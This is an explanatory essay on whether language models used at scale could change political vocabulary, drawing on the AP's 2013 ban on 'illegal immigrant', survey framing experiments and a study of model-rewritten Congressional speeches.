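# Whether language models used at scale could shift public political vocabulary

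## How a language model could change the words of politics

Political vocabulary is the stock of words and set phrases that a public uses for political issues, groups and policies. Party strategists, reporters, campaigners and ordinary speakers have always shaped it, and since late 2022 large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, have been another source. These models learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. People use them to draft letters, polish articles, summarise news and finish half-written sentences, and each task requires the model to choose some words over others. If a few models favour the same political words for millions of people, those words could become more common in public life, and the judgements they imply could spread with them. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and most of the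 evidence covers only one step of the process at a time.

### Contested terms

A contested term is one side's preferred word for something that the other side calls by a different name. The US federal tax on wealth passed on at death, for example, is called both the "estate tax" and the "death tax". Ochsner (2018), in *Stylistic Variation and Stancetaking in the U.S. House of Representatives*, counted both terms in a 2015 floor debate on repealing the tax. Republicans said "death tax" 34 times and "estate tax" 4 times. Democrats said "estate tax" 27 times and "death tax" 12 times, and half of those 12 came from one Democrat who had co-sponsored the repeal bill. Each name implies an argument about the tax. "Estate tax" is the term in the tax code, and it suggests that only people rich enough to own an estate will pay. "Death tax", which conservative opinion leaders began promoting in the mid-1990s,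 draws attention to when the government collects it.

Other issues have their own pairs. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", and "Russia's unprovoked invasion" with "Russia's special military operation". In US health policy, Democrats spoke of "comprehensive health reform" and Republicans of a "Washington takeover of health care" (Government Executive, 2016). The terms in a pair are seldom exact synonyms. "Undocumented" refers to missing papers and "illegal" to a broken law, so a writer has to stress one fact or the other, or use a longer description.

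Listeners also judge speakers by their choice of words. Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Partisan language in a polarized world*, ran two experiments with 1,121 Democrats and Republicans. In the first, as PsyPost's *More biased, more trustworthy* describes it, participants read statements by fictional people about political events, next to a factual account that they were to treat as accurate. One speaker might say that a measure would "expand voting rights", another that it would "reduce election security", and a third, in neutral terms, that it would "expand mail-in voting". Participants trusted speakers who used their own side's wording more than neutral speakers, and trusted speakers who used the other side's wording far less. So a person who keeps a model's wording may signal a loyalty they do not hold, and even neutral wording can make their allies trust them less than partisan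 wording would.

Words that nobody disputes can also signal a speaker's party, though more weakly. In *The Politics of Synonyms*, Kish (2021) reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested plain synonyms such as "financial" and "monetary", and found that people could link Republican speakers' choices to the right party more often than by chance. A check on a model's political wording that covers only the famous disputed pairs will miss some of these signals.

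### Political words also change without AI

The word "woke" changed meaning before most people had used a chatbot. In *The politics of language*, Bleich, AlZubaidy and colleagues (2025) tracked the word in mainstream media, Twitter and Google searches from 2010 to 2022. Black Americans first used it to urge one another to stay alert to racism and other social injustice. The political right later made it a label for what it saw as the left's hypersensitivity and oppressive tendencies. The language of Democrats and Republicans had been diverging for much longer, particularly since the 1980s, according to an analysis of speeches by 7,285 speakers in Congress described in Chicago Booth's *How to Talk Like a Democrat or a Republican*.

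Political vocabulary can change without a new generation of speakers. Gaurav Kamath of McGill University and colleagues traced more than 100 words through 7.9 million congressional speeches from 1873 to 2010. They found that speakers of all ages took up new meanings, with older speakers perhaps two or three years behind (McGill University, *Analysis of more than a century's worth of political speeches challenges theory*, 2025). Members of Congress are an unusual group, and adopting a new meaning for an old word differs from switching between two rival words. Still, adults' vocabulary can change within a few years, so a language model's influence could in principle show up quickly. Because vocabulary changed this quickly before language models existed, the spread of a political word since 2022 is not evidence of a model's influence without an estimate of how far the word would have spread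 anyway.

### Where a model's preferences come from

Default wording is the term a model uses when the user has not asked for a particular one. It arises in two stages. First, the model learns from a vast collection of web pages and other documents to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. If "estate" precedes "tax" more often than "death" does in sentences of a certain kind, the model gives "estate" the higher probability in similar sentences, without anyone having to decide this. The resulting base model continues text and tends to ignore instructions, so developers turn it into a chatbot through post-training. They train it on example conversations and adjust it further using ratings of its answers. Both the examples and the raters' tastes can favour some words over others.

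The political content of training data is lopsided, at least in the open datasets that outsiders can inspect. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples from six of these datasets. Only about 5% of pre-training documents and 2.5% of post-training documents had a recognisable political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from 1.66 in one pre-training collection to 6.29 in a set of example conversations. The policy positions in the data also correlated with those the models expressed, at an average of 0.88 across eight issues. This is an association, and Ceron and colleagues do not claim that changing the data would change the models in proportion. The finding also concerns positions rather than vocabulary, and a writer can express a position in either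 side's words.

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, came closer to measuring vocabulary. He compiled two-word phrases that members of one party in Congress used much more than the other, then had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. All 20 chatbots, from the GPT-4o generation and earlier, produced text closer to Democrats' phrasing than to Republicans'. Base models leaned the same way but much more mildly, which suggests that post-training causes much of the lean. Rozado adds that Democrats' phrases may simply be more common in everyday English. Many of the phrases, such as "gun violence" and "balanced budget", also name different subjects rather than the same subject in different words, so the measure mixes a model's choice of subject with its choice of words.

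Millions of users could meet the same preference, partly because a few products serve so many of them and partly because those products resemble one another. Ceron and colleagues chose models whose training collections barely overlapped, yet the policy positions in the four first-stage collections still correlated at 0.96 on average. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), however, a large panel of models played a member of the House of Representatives and voted on 1,221 past measures, and their positions covered nearly the whole range between the two parties. Whether models share a political lean therefore has to be checked for each set of models, and similar votes would not prove that they use similar vocabulary.

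### Four links between a model and public opinion

A model can change political opinion through vocabulary only if four things happen in order. First, the model's default wording differs from what the user would have written. Second, the user leaves that wording in a draft or, after repeated exposure, adopts it lastingly in their own speech, which is called entrenchment. Third, the wording spreads into public speech through articles, posts, speeches and broadcasts. Fourth, people who encounter it there start to think differently about the issue. This is a framing effect, a change in expressed opinion caused by how an issue is described.

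Any of these links can fail while the others hold. If a request already contains a contested term, the model may repeat that term instead of using its default. Users can delete a suggestion. A text with altered wording can stay in a private inbox or go unnoticed among the much larger output of parties and newsrooms. A word can also become common without changing anyone's mind, because people already hold firm views or recognise the word as the other side's. In some experiments, single words can change opinion, but this is evidence only for the last link.

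The effect also shrinks at each link in the chain. Suppose a model's default wording differs from the writer's own choice in one draft out of ten, and writers leave it in half of those cases. One text in twenty then changes, before anyone has read it. A model's wording can also reach people who never write with one, through chatbot answers and search summaries. For them, the second and third links hardly matter.

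### How many people and pages are involved

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*. Forty-nine percent used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though the size of the rise is approximate because the question changed in between. Twenty-four percent used chatbots daily. ChatGPT was the most popular, used by 44% of adults, followed by Gemini at 24%. Among employed adults, 38% used chatbots for tasks at work. Only 13% of all adults used chatbots to get news, but 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which is more than used chatbots for any purpose.

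How much of this ends up as public text is harder to measure. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector, which estimates whether a language model wrote or edited a text, on 490,000 English-language web pages. In the sample from July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Many of those pages predate ChatGPT, however, and among pages with a publication date after its release, the share was 35%.

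The methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives reasons to treat the higher figure with care. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a machine-readable date, and those pages are not a random sample. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT as AI-written, and most of these were presumably false alarms. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reports 35%, but for websites newly published by mid-2025, so the two figures measure different things and their match is partly luck.

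In the first part of 2026, the detector flagged 0.76% of pages on .gov sites, which belong to US government bodies, compared with 9.35% on .com sites. The .gov estimate is based on only about five flagged pages out of 669, and it is not far above the 0.2% to 0.4% that the detector flagged on such sites before ChatGPT existed. The web archive also under-represents pages behind paywalls and logins, where much journalism and political argument appears.

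### Four possible outcomes

Those who worry about steering, a shift of many people's wording in one political direction, point to the lean that Rozado measured and the reach that Pew measured. A small push in the same direction, repeated in millions of drafts, could alter the balance between two rival terms even if no developer intended it, and a developer who did intend it would have the means. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) identified a direction in one model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given a random text from each party, it ranks the two correctly about 19 times in 20. Strengthening or removing that component while the model was writing shifted its output. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that users will accept the model's wording, since Walker and colleagues' evidence suggests that half of them would distrust it if they noticed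 it.

Homogenisation, a fall in the variety of wording across writers, could happen even if language models had no partisan bias. The argument is that many writers who would each have phrased a thing differently now begin from similar drafts, so unusual phrasings drop out. Dolezal and colleagues found evidence that semantic diversity, the range of meanings that texts express, falls as AI-generated text increases. They did not find a statistically significant fall in stylistic diversity, which is closer to wording, and they did not study political text in particular. Rozado fears a narrowing of viewpoints, but also expects that cheaper training could let groups build models to suit their own outlook, which would work against homogenisation.

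A third view is that models will mostly repeat people's own words back to them. Mirroring is a model's tendency to move towards the political position signalled by the user's words or stated identity. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that post-training on human ratings may cause it by rewarding answers that agree with the person asking. Somebody who writes "death tax" would then get an answer that suits opponents of the tax, and somebody who writes "estate tax" would get one that suits its supporters. Neither vocabulary would replace the other, and the two might grow further apart. However, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured the positions in models' answers and did not test the effect on users, so it remains a conjecture that mirroring people's positions would entrench their vocabulary.

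The whole effect may also be small or correct itself. People get their political words from many places, and few of them turn to chatbots for politics. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. I would not rely heavily on that number, since people can also encounter a model's choice of contested terms in work emails or search summaries that have nothing to do with an election.

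The evidence for self-correction comes from web pages published since ChatGPT's release. Bestvater and colleagues counted how often these pages used a list of words typical of AI text, including "delve". The rate rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 28 in late 2025, then fell to 26 in early 2026, even as the share of AI-written pages kept growing. Newer models may use these words less, or writers may have learned to remove them. A decline over one half-year is weak evidence for either explanation, and em dashes, another mark of AI text, became more frequent over the same months. Readers had also learned to laugh at "delve", but they would have much less reason to notice a contested term that half the public already considers normal.

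## The Associated Press drops "illegal immigrant", and other tests of single words

The clearest test of whether one contested term can move public opinion dates from April 2013, when the Associated Press (AP) stopped using "illegal immigrant". Newspapers, broadcasters and websites reprint the US news agency's reports, often with few changes, and many newsrooms follow its usage guide, the AP Stylebook, in their own writing. The term disappeared from the AP copy that local papers received, whether or not their editors agreed with the change. Researchers could then compare places where AP copy made up much of the immigration news with places where it made up little.

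### What the agency changed

The AP had defended the term months earlier. In October 2012, Poynter reported, its deputy managing editor, Tom Kent, told staff in a memo that "illegal immigrant" was the appropriate term for people living in the United States without legal status. Writers did not have to use it. MPR News' *The 'illegal immigrant' usage explained* (2013) quotes earlier AP guidance that also allowed them to write that someone had "crossed the border illegally".

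The National Association of Hispanic Journalists began lobbying newsrooms to drop the term in 2006, and 46% of Latino voters in a Fox News Latino poll called it offensive, according to The World's *AP drops illegal immigrant why it matters* (2016). In *'Illegal immigrant' no more*, Colford relayed for the AP a more general reason from its executive editor, Kathleen Carroll. She said the Stylebook was already replacing labels for people with descriptions, such as "schizophrenic" with "diagnosed with schizophrenia", so for consistency "illegal" should describe only actions, not people.

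The AP's new entry also ruled out "undocumented", the other side's term, because a person may have plenty of documents and lack only the ones required for legal residence. It ruled out "illegal alien" and "illegals" as well. Writers could say that someone was living in or had entered a country illegally or without legal permission, and they could use the banned terms in direct quotations.

News organizations followed the AP's rule unevenly, even though it was famous and came from the industry's standard guide. Several large newspapers, including USA Today and the Los Angeles Times, dropped "illegal immigrant" within weeks. Twenty months later, CJR's *'Illegal,' 'undocumented,' or something else?* (2014) found that Reuters and The Wall Street Journal still preferred the term and that it sometimes slipped into the AP's own reports. Many local papers that gave it up ignored the rest of the rule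 and chose "undocumented". An editor at the Naples Daily News in Florida said that the AP's substitute was "odd" and that "undocumented", whatever its flaws, was not a loaded word.

### Which outlets changed their wording

The economist Milena Djourelova saw that the uneven change in wording across outlets was partly predictable from how much each one relied on the AP. After April 2013, a local paper that filled its immigration coverage with AP reports would use "illegal immigrant" less even if nobody there had thought about the matter, because the text arrived without the term. A paper that wrote its own coverage would change its wording only if its staff decided to. Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, compared the change at outlets that relied heavily on the AP with the change at outlets that relied on it less. This approach, called a difference-in-differences design,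 removes fixed differences between outlets and any national trend that affected all of them equally.

To measure reliance on the AP, she counted how many articles per 1,000 came from the AP and used the word "immigrant" before the ban. Djourelova's *Online Appendix* (2023) describes an algorithm for finding copied articles, including uncredited ones. It compared each article's opening with the previous day's AP reports and flagged the article as copied if more than half of the text was identical. Even when at least 90% of the text matched, outlets credited the AP no more than 60% of the time, so many readers had no way of knowing whose wording they were reading.

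After the ban, the term almost disappeared from the AP's own reports. Across the 2,385 outlets that Djourelova analysed, the average share of articles mentioning "immigrant" that also used "illegal immigrant" fell from 24.7% before the ban to 13.5% after it. At daily print newspapers it fell from 30.3% to 16.1%. The share fell 7.2 percentage points further at outlets with above-median reliance on the AP than at the rest, and 4.5 points further among daily print papers alone. In an earlier version of the research, the 2020 working paper *Media Persuasion through Slanted Language*, Djourelova put the relative decline at AP-reliant outlets at 28%.

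Copying accounted for most of this extra decline. Djourelova measured reliance on a roughly logarithmic scale, where each additional unit means nearly three times as much AP material. For each unit, the share of daily papers' "immigrant" articles that both came from the AP and contained the term fell by 1.30 percentage points. For articles not taken from the AP, the fall was 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Journalists at AP-reliant dailies therefore did not drop the term from their own writing any faster than journalists elsewhere. When websites and other outlets are included, there is a small spillover of 0.34 points into original articles. Among newspapers, only the most left-leaning quarter shows signs of a spillover.

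Multiplying the effect per unit of reliance on the AP by the average daily paper's reliance gives a rough estimate that copied text accounted for about 3 percentage points of the total fall of 14. The other 11 points or so would have happened even at papers that took nothing from the AP. Some of that may still be due to the Stylebook, which editors can follow without reprinting AP text, and some to campaigners or broader changes in the debate. Crediting the ban with the whole national decline would therefore go far beyond what the comparison can support.

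### Which opinions moved

To measure opinions, Djourelova used the 2009 to 2017 waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey of US adults. Respondents saw a list of immigration policies and ticked all those they supported. Her main analysis covers 192,072 respondents in 2,143 counties. She assigned each county a level of exposure based on the newspapers that circulated there, then tested whether opinion changed more after the ban in the more exposed counties.

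About 55% of respondents supported more border security, which in most years meant more patrols on the Mexican border. After the ban, support was 0.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional exposure (a typical difference between two respondents' counties). This drop is about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats, according to the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023). Support also fell for fining businesses that hire immigrants without legal status, denying those immigrants public services, and letting police question people they suspect of being in the country illegally.

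Djourelova's results are firmer for border security, employers and police than for legal status and public services. The estimates for granting legal status to long-term workers without a criminal record have the same sign as the others but are not statistically significant in any single year. The estimates for public services are also weak when she separates the years, though few survey waves included that option.

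Another advantage of the border question is that most versions of it contained no label for immigrants, so a change in answers must come from something respondents already had in mind, not from a label in the question. The options on legal status, employers and services contained the words "illegal immigrants" both before and after the ban, because the survey's designers did not follow the AP.

Views shifted most among self-described moderates and people in places with few immigrants. This is consistent with the wording having persuaded them, because committed partisans have firmer views and people with immigrant neighbours have other sources of information. In the 2020 version, the effect came from frequent newspaper readers. Djourelova found no effect on intended votes for president, Senate or House, on approval of the president, or on the Republican vote share in elections.

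### Could something else explain the shift?

In 2013 Congress was also debating a major immigration reform, which President Obama wanted as part of his legacy, and other news organisations were changing their own rules. These events would not bias the comparison if they affected all counties alike, but AP-reliant counties might have diverged from the others even without the AP's change. A local paper that relies on agency copy may have few reporters and serve a county whose politics were changing for other reasons.

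Djourelova found that reliance on the AP was only weakly related to a county's income, education, ethnic make-up, Republican vote and other characteristics, and she let the influence of such characteristics vary from year to year. The result for an index of all the immigration questions held when she compared counties only within the same state or media market, and when she allowed each county its own steady trend. Opinion in more and less exposed counties had not been diverging significantly in 2010 and 2011. Measuring reliance two or three years before the ban, when no outlet could have been adjusting to it, reduced the border-security estimate by about a third.

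Two further comparisons are more informative. Reuters, a rival agency, did not change its wording until 2014, and then less abruptly. When Djourelova measured reliance on Reuters instead of the AP, the effect disappeared, so it does not seem to be a general feature of places whose papers use agency copy. She also tested nine questions on other subjects, including abortion, gay marriage, Obamacare and military intervention, and found no effect on the answers to any of them, so exposed counties were evidently not becoming more liberal in general.

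These checks leave a narrower alternative, that opinion shifted on immigration alone and the shift happened to follow reliance on the AP but not on Reuters. It is hard to say what would have caused that. Apart from the banned term and its substitutes, the AP's coverage, which is the obvious candidate, did not change in amount, political slant or emotional tone.

I trust the direction of the effect more than its magnitude per word. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered the share of local "immigrant" articles containing the term by just under 2 percentage points, but lowered support for border security by 0.8 points. At that rate, removing the term entirely from papers that had used it in 30% of such articles would cut support by about 13 points, roughly a third of the partisan gap. Few researchers would expect two words to have so large an effect. The estimate is imprecise,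 and part of the explanation may be that local broadcasters and websites also use AP copy, so residents lost more mentions of the term than the newspaper counts show. It is also odd that, once Djourelova controlled for county and year, a county's opinions did not track its papers' overall use of the term, only the part of the change that AP reliance predicts. Noise in the newspaper counts could produce this pattern, as could papers adjusting their wording to suit their readers.

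AP writers mostly responded to the ban by omitting direct references to legal status. The approved substitutes were wordy, and at AP-reliant outlets they made up for less than a fifth of the lost uses of "illegal immigrant". Readers often saw "immigrants" where they had once seen "illegal immigrants", and the shorter term both has a gentler tone and describes a larger group of people. Djourelova's natural experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

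### Changing one label in a survey question

Survey experiments can separate them because researchers choose which words change. Each respondent gets one version of a question at random, so any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the wording. Political scientists distinguish equivalency framing, where the versions describe the same thing in different words, from issue framing, often called emphasis framing, where they draw attention to different aspects of it.

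Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes (2013), in *"Illegal," "Undocumented," or "Unauthorized"*, tested the three labels in a survey of 2,188 people in November 2007. Each respondent was randomly assigned one label in questions about three policies: a route to legal status, the DREAM Act (a bill to legalise some immigrants who study or join the military), and automatic citizenship for children born in the country. The label made no significant difference to average support for any of the policies. Opposition to legalisation was very slightly lower with "illegal", the reverse of what campaigners on both sides would have predicted.

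Changing the description of the policy shifted opinion much more. Half the respondents were asked whether immigrants should get "amnesty", and half whether they should have an opportunity to eventually become citizens. The second wording nearly eliminated net opposition, shifting answers by 17% of the scale. Adding that the DREAM Act's beneficiaries had come to the country as young children raised support by 9% of the scale. These changes also involved only a few words, but "amnesty" suggests unconditional forgiveness, which a reader can reasonably oppose while supporting citizenship for people who earn it.

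Other experiments have found that the label for immigrants does affect people's answers. Djourelova collected six studies and converted their results to a common measure of how much lower the average anti-immigrant or restrictive answer was with the more favourable wording. Besides Merolla and colleagues, the studies are Pearson (2010), Knoll and colleagues (2011), Ommundsen and colleagues (2014), Rucker and colleagues (2019) and McCabe and colleagues (2021).

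| Wording compared | Study | Change in restrictive or negative answers |
|---|---|---|
| "undocumented workers" / "illegal aliens" | Pearson | −10.6% |
| "undocumented immigrants" / "illegal immigrants" | Knoll and colleagues | no effect |
| "undocumented immigrant" / "illegal immigrant" | Ommundsen and colleagues | −8.1% |
| "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented immigrant" / "illegal alien" | Ommundsen and colleagues | +12.7% |
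| "undocumented" / "illegal" / "unauthorized" | Merolla and colleagues | no effect |
| "undocumented immigrants" / "illegal immigrants" | Rucker and colleagues | −9.1% |
| "Latino immigrants" / "undocumented Latino immigrants" | McCabe and colleagues | −6.3% |
| "immigrants" / "illegal immigrants" | Rucker and colleagues | −29.1% |
| "opportunity to become citizen" / "amnesty" | Merolla and colleagues | −17.8% |

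When only the tone changes, answers typically shift by between zero and 10%, with one comparison in the unexpected direction. These percentages are relative to the comparison group's average answer, not percentage points. They cover both views of immigrants and views of policy, so I would not average them.

Rucker and colleagues' two results are the most useful for interpreting the AP's ban. Replacing "illegal" with "undocumented" lowered negative answers by 9%. Removing the adjective lowered them by 29%, presumably because many respondents then had legal immigrants in mind. Since AP writers mostly left out legal status, much of what Djourelova measured may be the effect of removing the adjective. If so, her study is weaker evidence than it first appears about replacing one side's word with the other's, and stronger evidence about omitting a fact.

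### When a label changes the subject

The same difficulty affects the best-known wording experiment in US polling. The General Social Survey, a national survey that then interviewed about 1,500 adults in a typical year, randomly varied whether it asked respondents about spending on "welfare" or on "assistance to the poor". Rasinski (1989), in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, reported that from 1984 to 1986 between 20% and 25% thought the country spent too little on "welfare", compared with 63% to 65% for "assistance to the poor". That gap of about 40 percentage points is very large for survey research.

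Part of the difference comes from what respondents take the words to mean, rather than from tone. Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, found that "welfare" also brought waste and bureaucracy to mind, much more than "poor" did. Huber and Paris (2013) found that respondents understood the two phrases to cover different programmes. Somebody who wants more money for food banks and less for cash benefits can therefore answer the two questions differently without contradiction.

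"Death tax" and "estate tax" come closer to meaning the same thing. In a 2002 national election survey that Bartels discusses in *Unequal Democracy* (2008), half the respondents were asked about abolishing the "estate tax" and half about abolishing the "death tax". Large majorities of both groups favoured abolition, and the label made little difference. Both versions of the question described the tax as one on large inheritances, which may have removed the most important false impression that "death tax" can create, that everyone who dies will owe it. News articles and chatbots may use the term without that explanation.

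Two substitutions by a language model can therefore look alike in a count of partisan words but have quite different consequences. Replacing "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented immigrants" in a draft keeps the sentence about the same people, but replacing it with "immigrants" may change the claim. A sentence about the cost of housing people without legal status can then become a false one about immigrants in general.

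### Familiar words and reactions against them

Merolla and colleagues suggest that their null result may have depended on the news of the time. They searched stories from four newspapers and three cable channels between 2007 and 2011. Of the stories about immigrants without legal status, 96% used "illegal", 3% used "undocumented" and less than 1% used "unauthorized". A word that respondents have rarely seen or heard may carry few associations. The larger effects found by Pearson, Ommundsen and Rucker don't establish whether timing explains the null result, because those studies differ in their samples and questions as well as in their dates. But if a widely used model made a rare term common, experiments conducted while the term was rare could underestimate its later influence.

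The immigration experiments offer little sign that people resent an unfamiliar term as an attempt to manipulate them. The one clear backlash was against the familiar word. Immigrants in Merolla and colleagues' survey were about 10 percentage points more likely to take the most favourable position on the DREAM Act when the question said "illegal" than when it said "undocumented", and 14 points more likely than when it said "unauthorized". The children of immigrants showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Of the five characteristics examined, only family migration history changed how people responded to the wording, and some of the results meet only a lenient standard of significance. Still, they illustrate how a hostile label can strengthen support among the people it describes.

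Sceptics doubt that new names achieve much in the long run. The Week's *'Illegal immigrant'* quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who argued that "changing the name will not change how people feel". "Illegal immigrant" was once the kinder replacement for "illegal alien", and it acquired the hostility that its users felt. This is a reasonable account of how a word's connotations change over decades, but a new word could still have an effect in the years before it becomes as hostile as the old one. Djourelova's results cover only about four years after the ban.

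### How large and how lasting framing effects are

Most research on framing tests longer passages that stress one argument or another, and only a small part tests single words. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had effects on attitudes and emotions that were medium-sized by the field's conventions, and negligible effects on behaviour. In the more realistic experiments, where participants encountered competing frames, the effects were small.

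That average should not be applied directly to a model's choice between two contested terms. A frame in these experiments may be a whole paragraph that gives reasons, and participants typically read it just before answering. One word in a long article is a far weaker stimulus, though a reader may see it hundreds of times. The finding on behaviour is consistent with Djourelova's, since the AP's ban changed some policy views but not votes.

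The effect of competing messages depends partly on how quickly the effect of each one fades. Chong and Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, ran two experiments in which people received opposing messages either together or some time apart. Messages received together cancelled out. When they came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who thought carefully about the messages as they received them tended to keep their first opinion. This suggests that how often people encounter a word, and what else they hear in between, matter more than the effect of reading it once.

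The effect of the AP's ban did not fade during the years Djourelova studied. Her estimate for border security was negligible in late 2013, clear by 2014, and about as large in 2017. But the AP kept supplying copy without the term throughout that period. Her study shows that an effect can last while the new wording continues, but it does not show what would happen if the old wording came back.

The public's vocabulary has been less stable. Mother Jones' *Anti-Immigrant Language Is Rising* reports that internet searches about "illegal" immigrants outnumbered those about "undocumented" immigrants by 7 to 1 in 2016 and by 3 to 1 in 2020. By 2024 the ratio had risen to 5 to 1, as Donald Trump and his allies talked about immigration more often and more harshly. Searches are a crude measure, and people may type words they have just heard without adopting them. Even so, a rule in a style guide evidently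 was not enough to keep the public's wording from changing under pressure from a determined political campaign.

### A style guide and a model's default wording

The AP's copy is the closest precedent for a model's default wording, because in both cases other people publish text from a central source with little editing. A busy editor in 2013 could have restored "illegal immigrant" to an AP report but had little reason to, and someone who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a newsletter has similarly little reason to change its wording. Readers often cannot see whose rules shaped the wording, whether the text is uncredited AP copy or AI-written.

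Daily papers that relied on the AP changed their wording in the articles they copied, but hardly at all in the ones they wrote themselves. If language models work similarly, published text could shift a good deal while the people publishing it keep their own vocabulary, and the effect would shrink whenever they stopped using the models. Showing that the new wording had become entrenched would require separate evidence. Many local papers also rejected the AP's long-winded substitutes in favour of "undocumented", which shows that people do edit a default they find clumsy.

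The comparison with the AP is limited because a model's wording is set differently. The AP wrote a dated rule, defended it in public and invited complaints. A model's default wording usually comes from probabilities that nobody has written down. It can vary between requests, change with an update, or give way to a contested term in the user's question. Chatbot users can therefore each receive different text, whereas the AP's readers all received the same text. A model's slight preference for one term might be diluted in a way that the AP's ban was not, or it might go unnoticed for longer because no single document reveals it.

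Models supply words to writers as well as readers. A subscriber to a local paper in 2013 only read the AP's words, but a person who drafts a letter with a model presents its words as their own, and experiments on writing assistants suggest that this can itself affect what the writer thinks. However, the writer can delete the term or ask for another, which the subscriber could not do.

Researchers will also find the effect harder to measure. Djourelova could treat exposure as close to accidental because few people choose where to live by how much agency copy the local paper prints. People choose whether to use a chatbot, however, and users often differ from non-users in age, work and education. A new model usually reaches all its users within days, so there may be no comparable group still reading the old wording.

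## Texts from the US Congress rewritten by a model

Many people write their own draft and ask a model only to polish it. If the model's default wording leans towards one party, polishing could add some of that lean to the text, and researchers can look for it by comparing the draft with the polished version. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with speeches from the US Congress in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. In the study, which Nature Human Behaviour published in August 2026, computer programs trained to tell Republican speeches from Democratic ones tended to attribute polished Republican speeches to Democrats.

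### Guessing a speaker's party before and after

The speeches came from the Congressional Record and ran from the 43rd Congress, which first met in 1873, to the 114th, which ended in early 2017. Sourati and colleagues chose 710 members, balanced by party, sex and four age groups, and used each member's longest speeches, up to about 4,000 words per member. They gave the texts to GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro. Of the two main instructions, neither of which mentioned politics or tone, one asked the model to rephrase the text and the other asked it to rewrite the text with "the best syntax and grammar" and any other necessary revisions.

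Sourati and colleagues also used original speeches to train classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. They then used the classifiers to predict the party of speakers who were not in the training data, once from the original text and once from the rewritten version. Some classifiers used word counts, and others used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The researchers repeated the training many times with different random splits of the data.

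Sourati and colleagues scored the classifier's guesses with F1, which combines precision and recall. For Democrats, precision is the share of the classifier's "Democrat" labels that are right, and recall is the share of Democrats' speeches that it labels correctly. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Suppose a classifier receives 50 speeches from each party and labels 60 of them "Democrat", 40 correctly. Its precision is 40/60, its recall is 40/50, and its F1 for Democrats is .73. Of its 40 "Republican" labels, 30 are right, which gives an F1 of .67 for Republicans. They used the average of the two parties' scores, which is .70 in this example.

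The classifiers' average F1 was .664 on the original speeches and .591 on the rewritten ones, compared with .490 for random guessing. They could therefore predict party only modestly well from the originals, and rewriting removed about two-fifths of their advantage over guessing.

After rewriting, the classifiers labelled more authors as Democrats, including some who were Republicans, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.35. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Here it compares the average number of guesses that changed towards each party per training run of a classifier. A d of 1.35 therefore means that the lean towards "Democrat" was consistent from run to run. It does not measure how many speeches were labelled differently, or how Democratic any of them came to sound. The hundreds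 of runs also reused the same 710 texts, so they are not independent tests.

### What the classifiers may have picked up

The classifiers had only two labels to choose from, and they had learned both from unedited speeches. If a model changes every speech in the same way, and the change resembles something that distinguished Democrats in the originals, the guesses will move towards "Democrat" even if every political term stays the same. A move in that direction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models replaced Republicans' vocabulary with Democrats'.

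The models changed a lot besides politics. When GPT-3.5 rephrased the speeches, average pronoun use fell from 0.52 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the use of positive-emotion words rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of questions asked by members of Congress, Democrats used more positive words than Republicans. A classifier that had learned a similar difference from speeches would label the more positive version "Democrat", regardless of the speaker's position on issues such as taxes.

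Formality is another possible explanation. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that AI revision of personal narratives consistently makes the prose more polished, replacing contractions with full forms and informal phrases with standard ones. Instructions to preserve the writer's voice prevented many additions but were less effective at keeping contractions and the first person. Sourati and colleagues' classifiers also labelled speakers "older" and "male" more often when their speeches had been rewritten. A more formal style might explain that, whereas a preference for one party's policies would not.

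A model asked to rephrase 4,000 words may also return far fewer, and differences in length can produce false findings about political language. Party labels don't necessarily reflect ideology, either. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) describes a classifier for Austria's parliament, where coalition partners came to sound more alike and opposition parties diverged from them. Democrats controlled the US House for forty years until 1995, so part of what a classifier learns as "Democrat" may be the language of the party in power.

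Some of the drop in F1 from .664 to .591 may also come from this lean rather than from the two parties' speeches becoming more alike. In the example above, a classifier that labelled all 100 speeches "Democrat" would score only .33, even if the speeches still differed by party as clearly as before. New classifiers trained on the rewritten speeches could separate the two effects, but Sourati and colleagues reused the ones trained on the originals.

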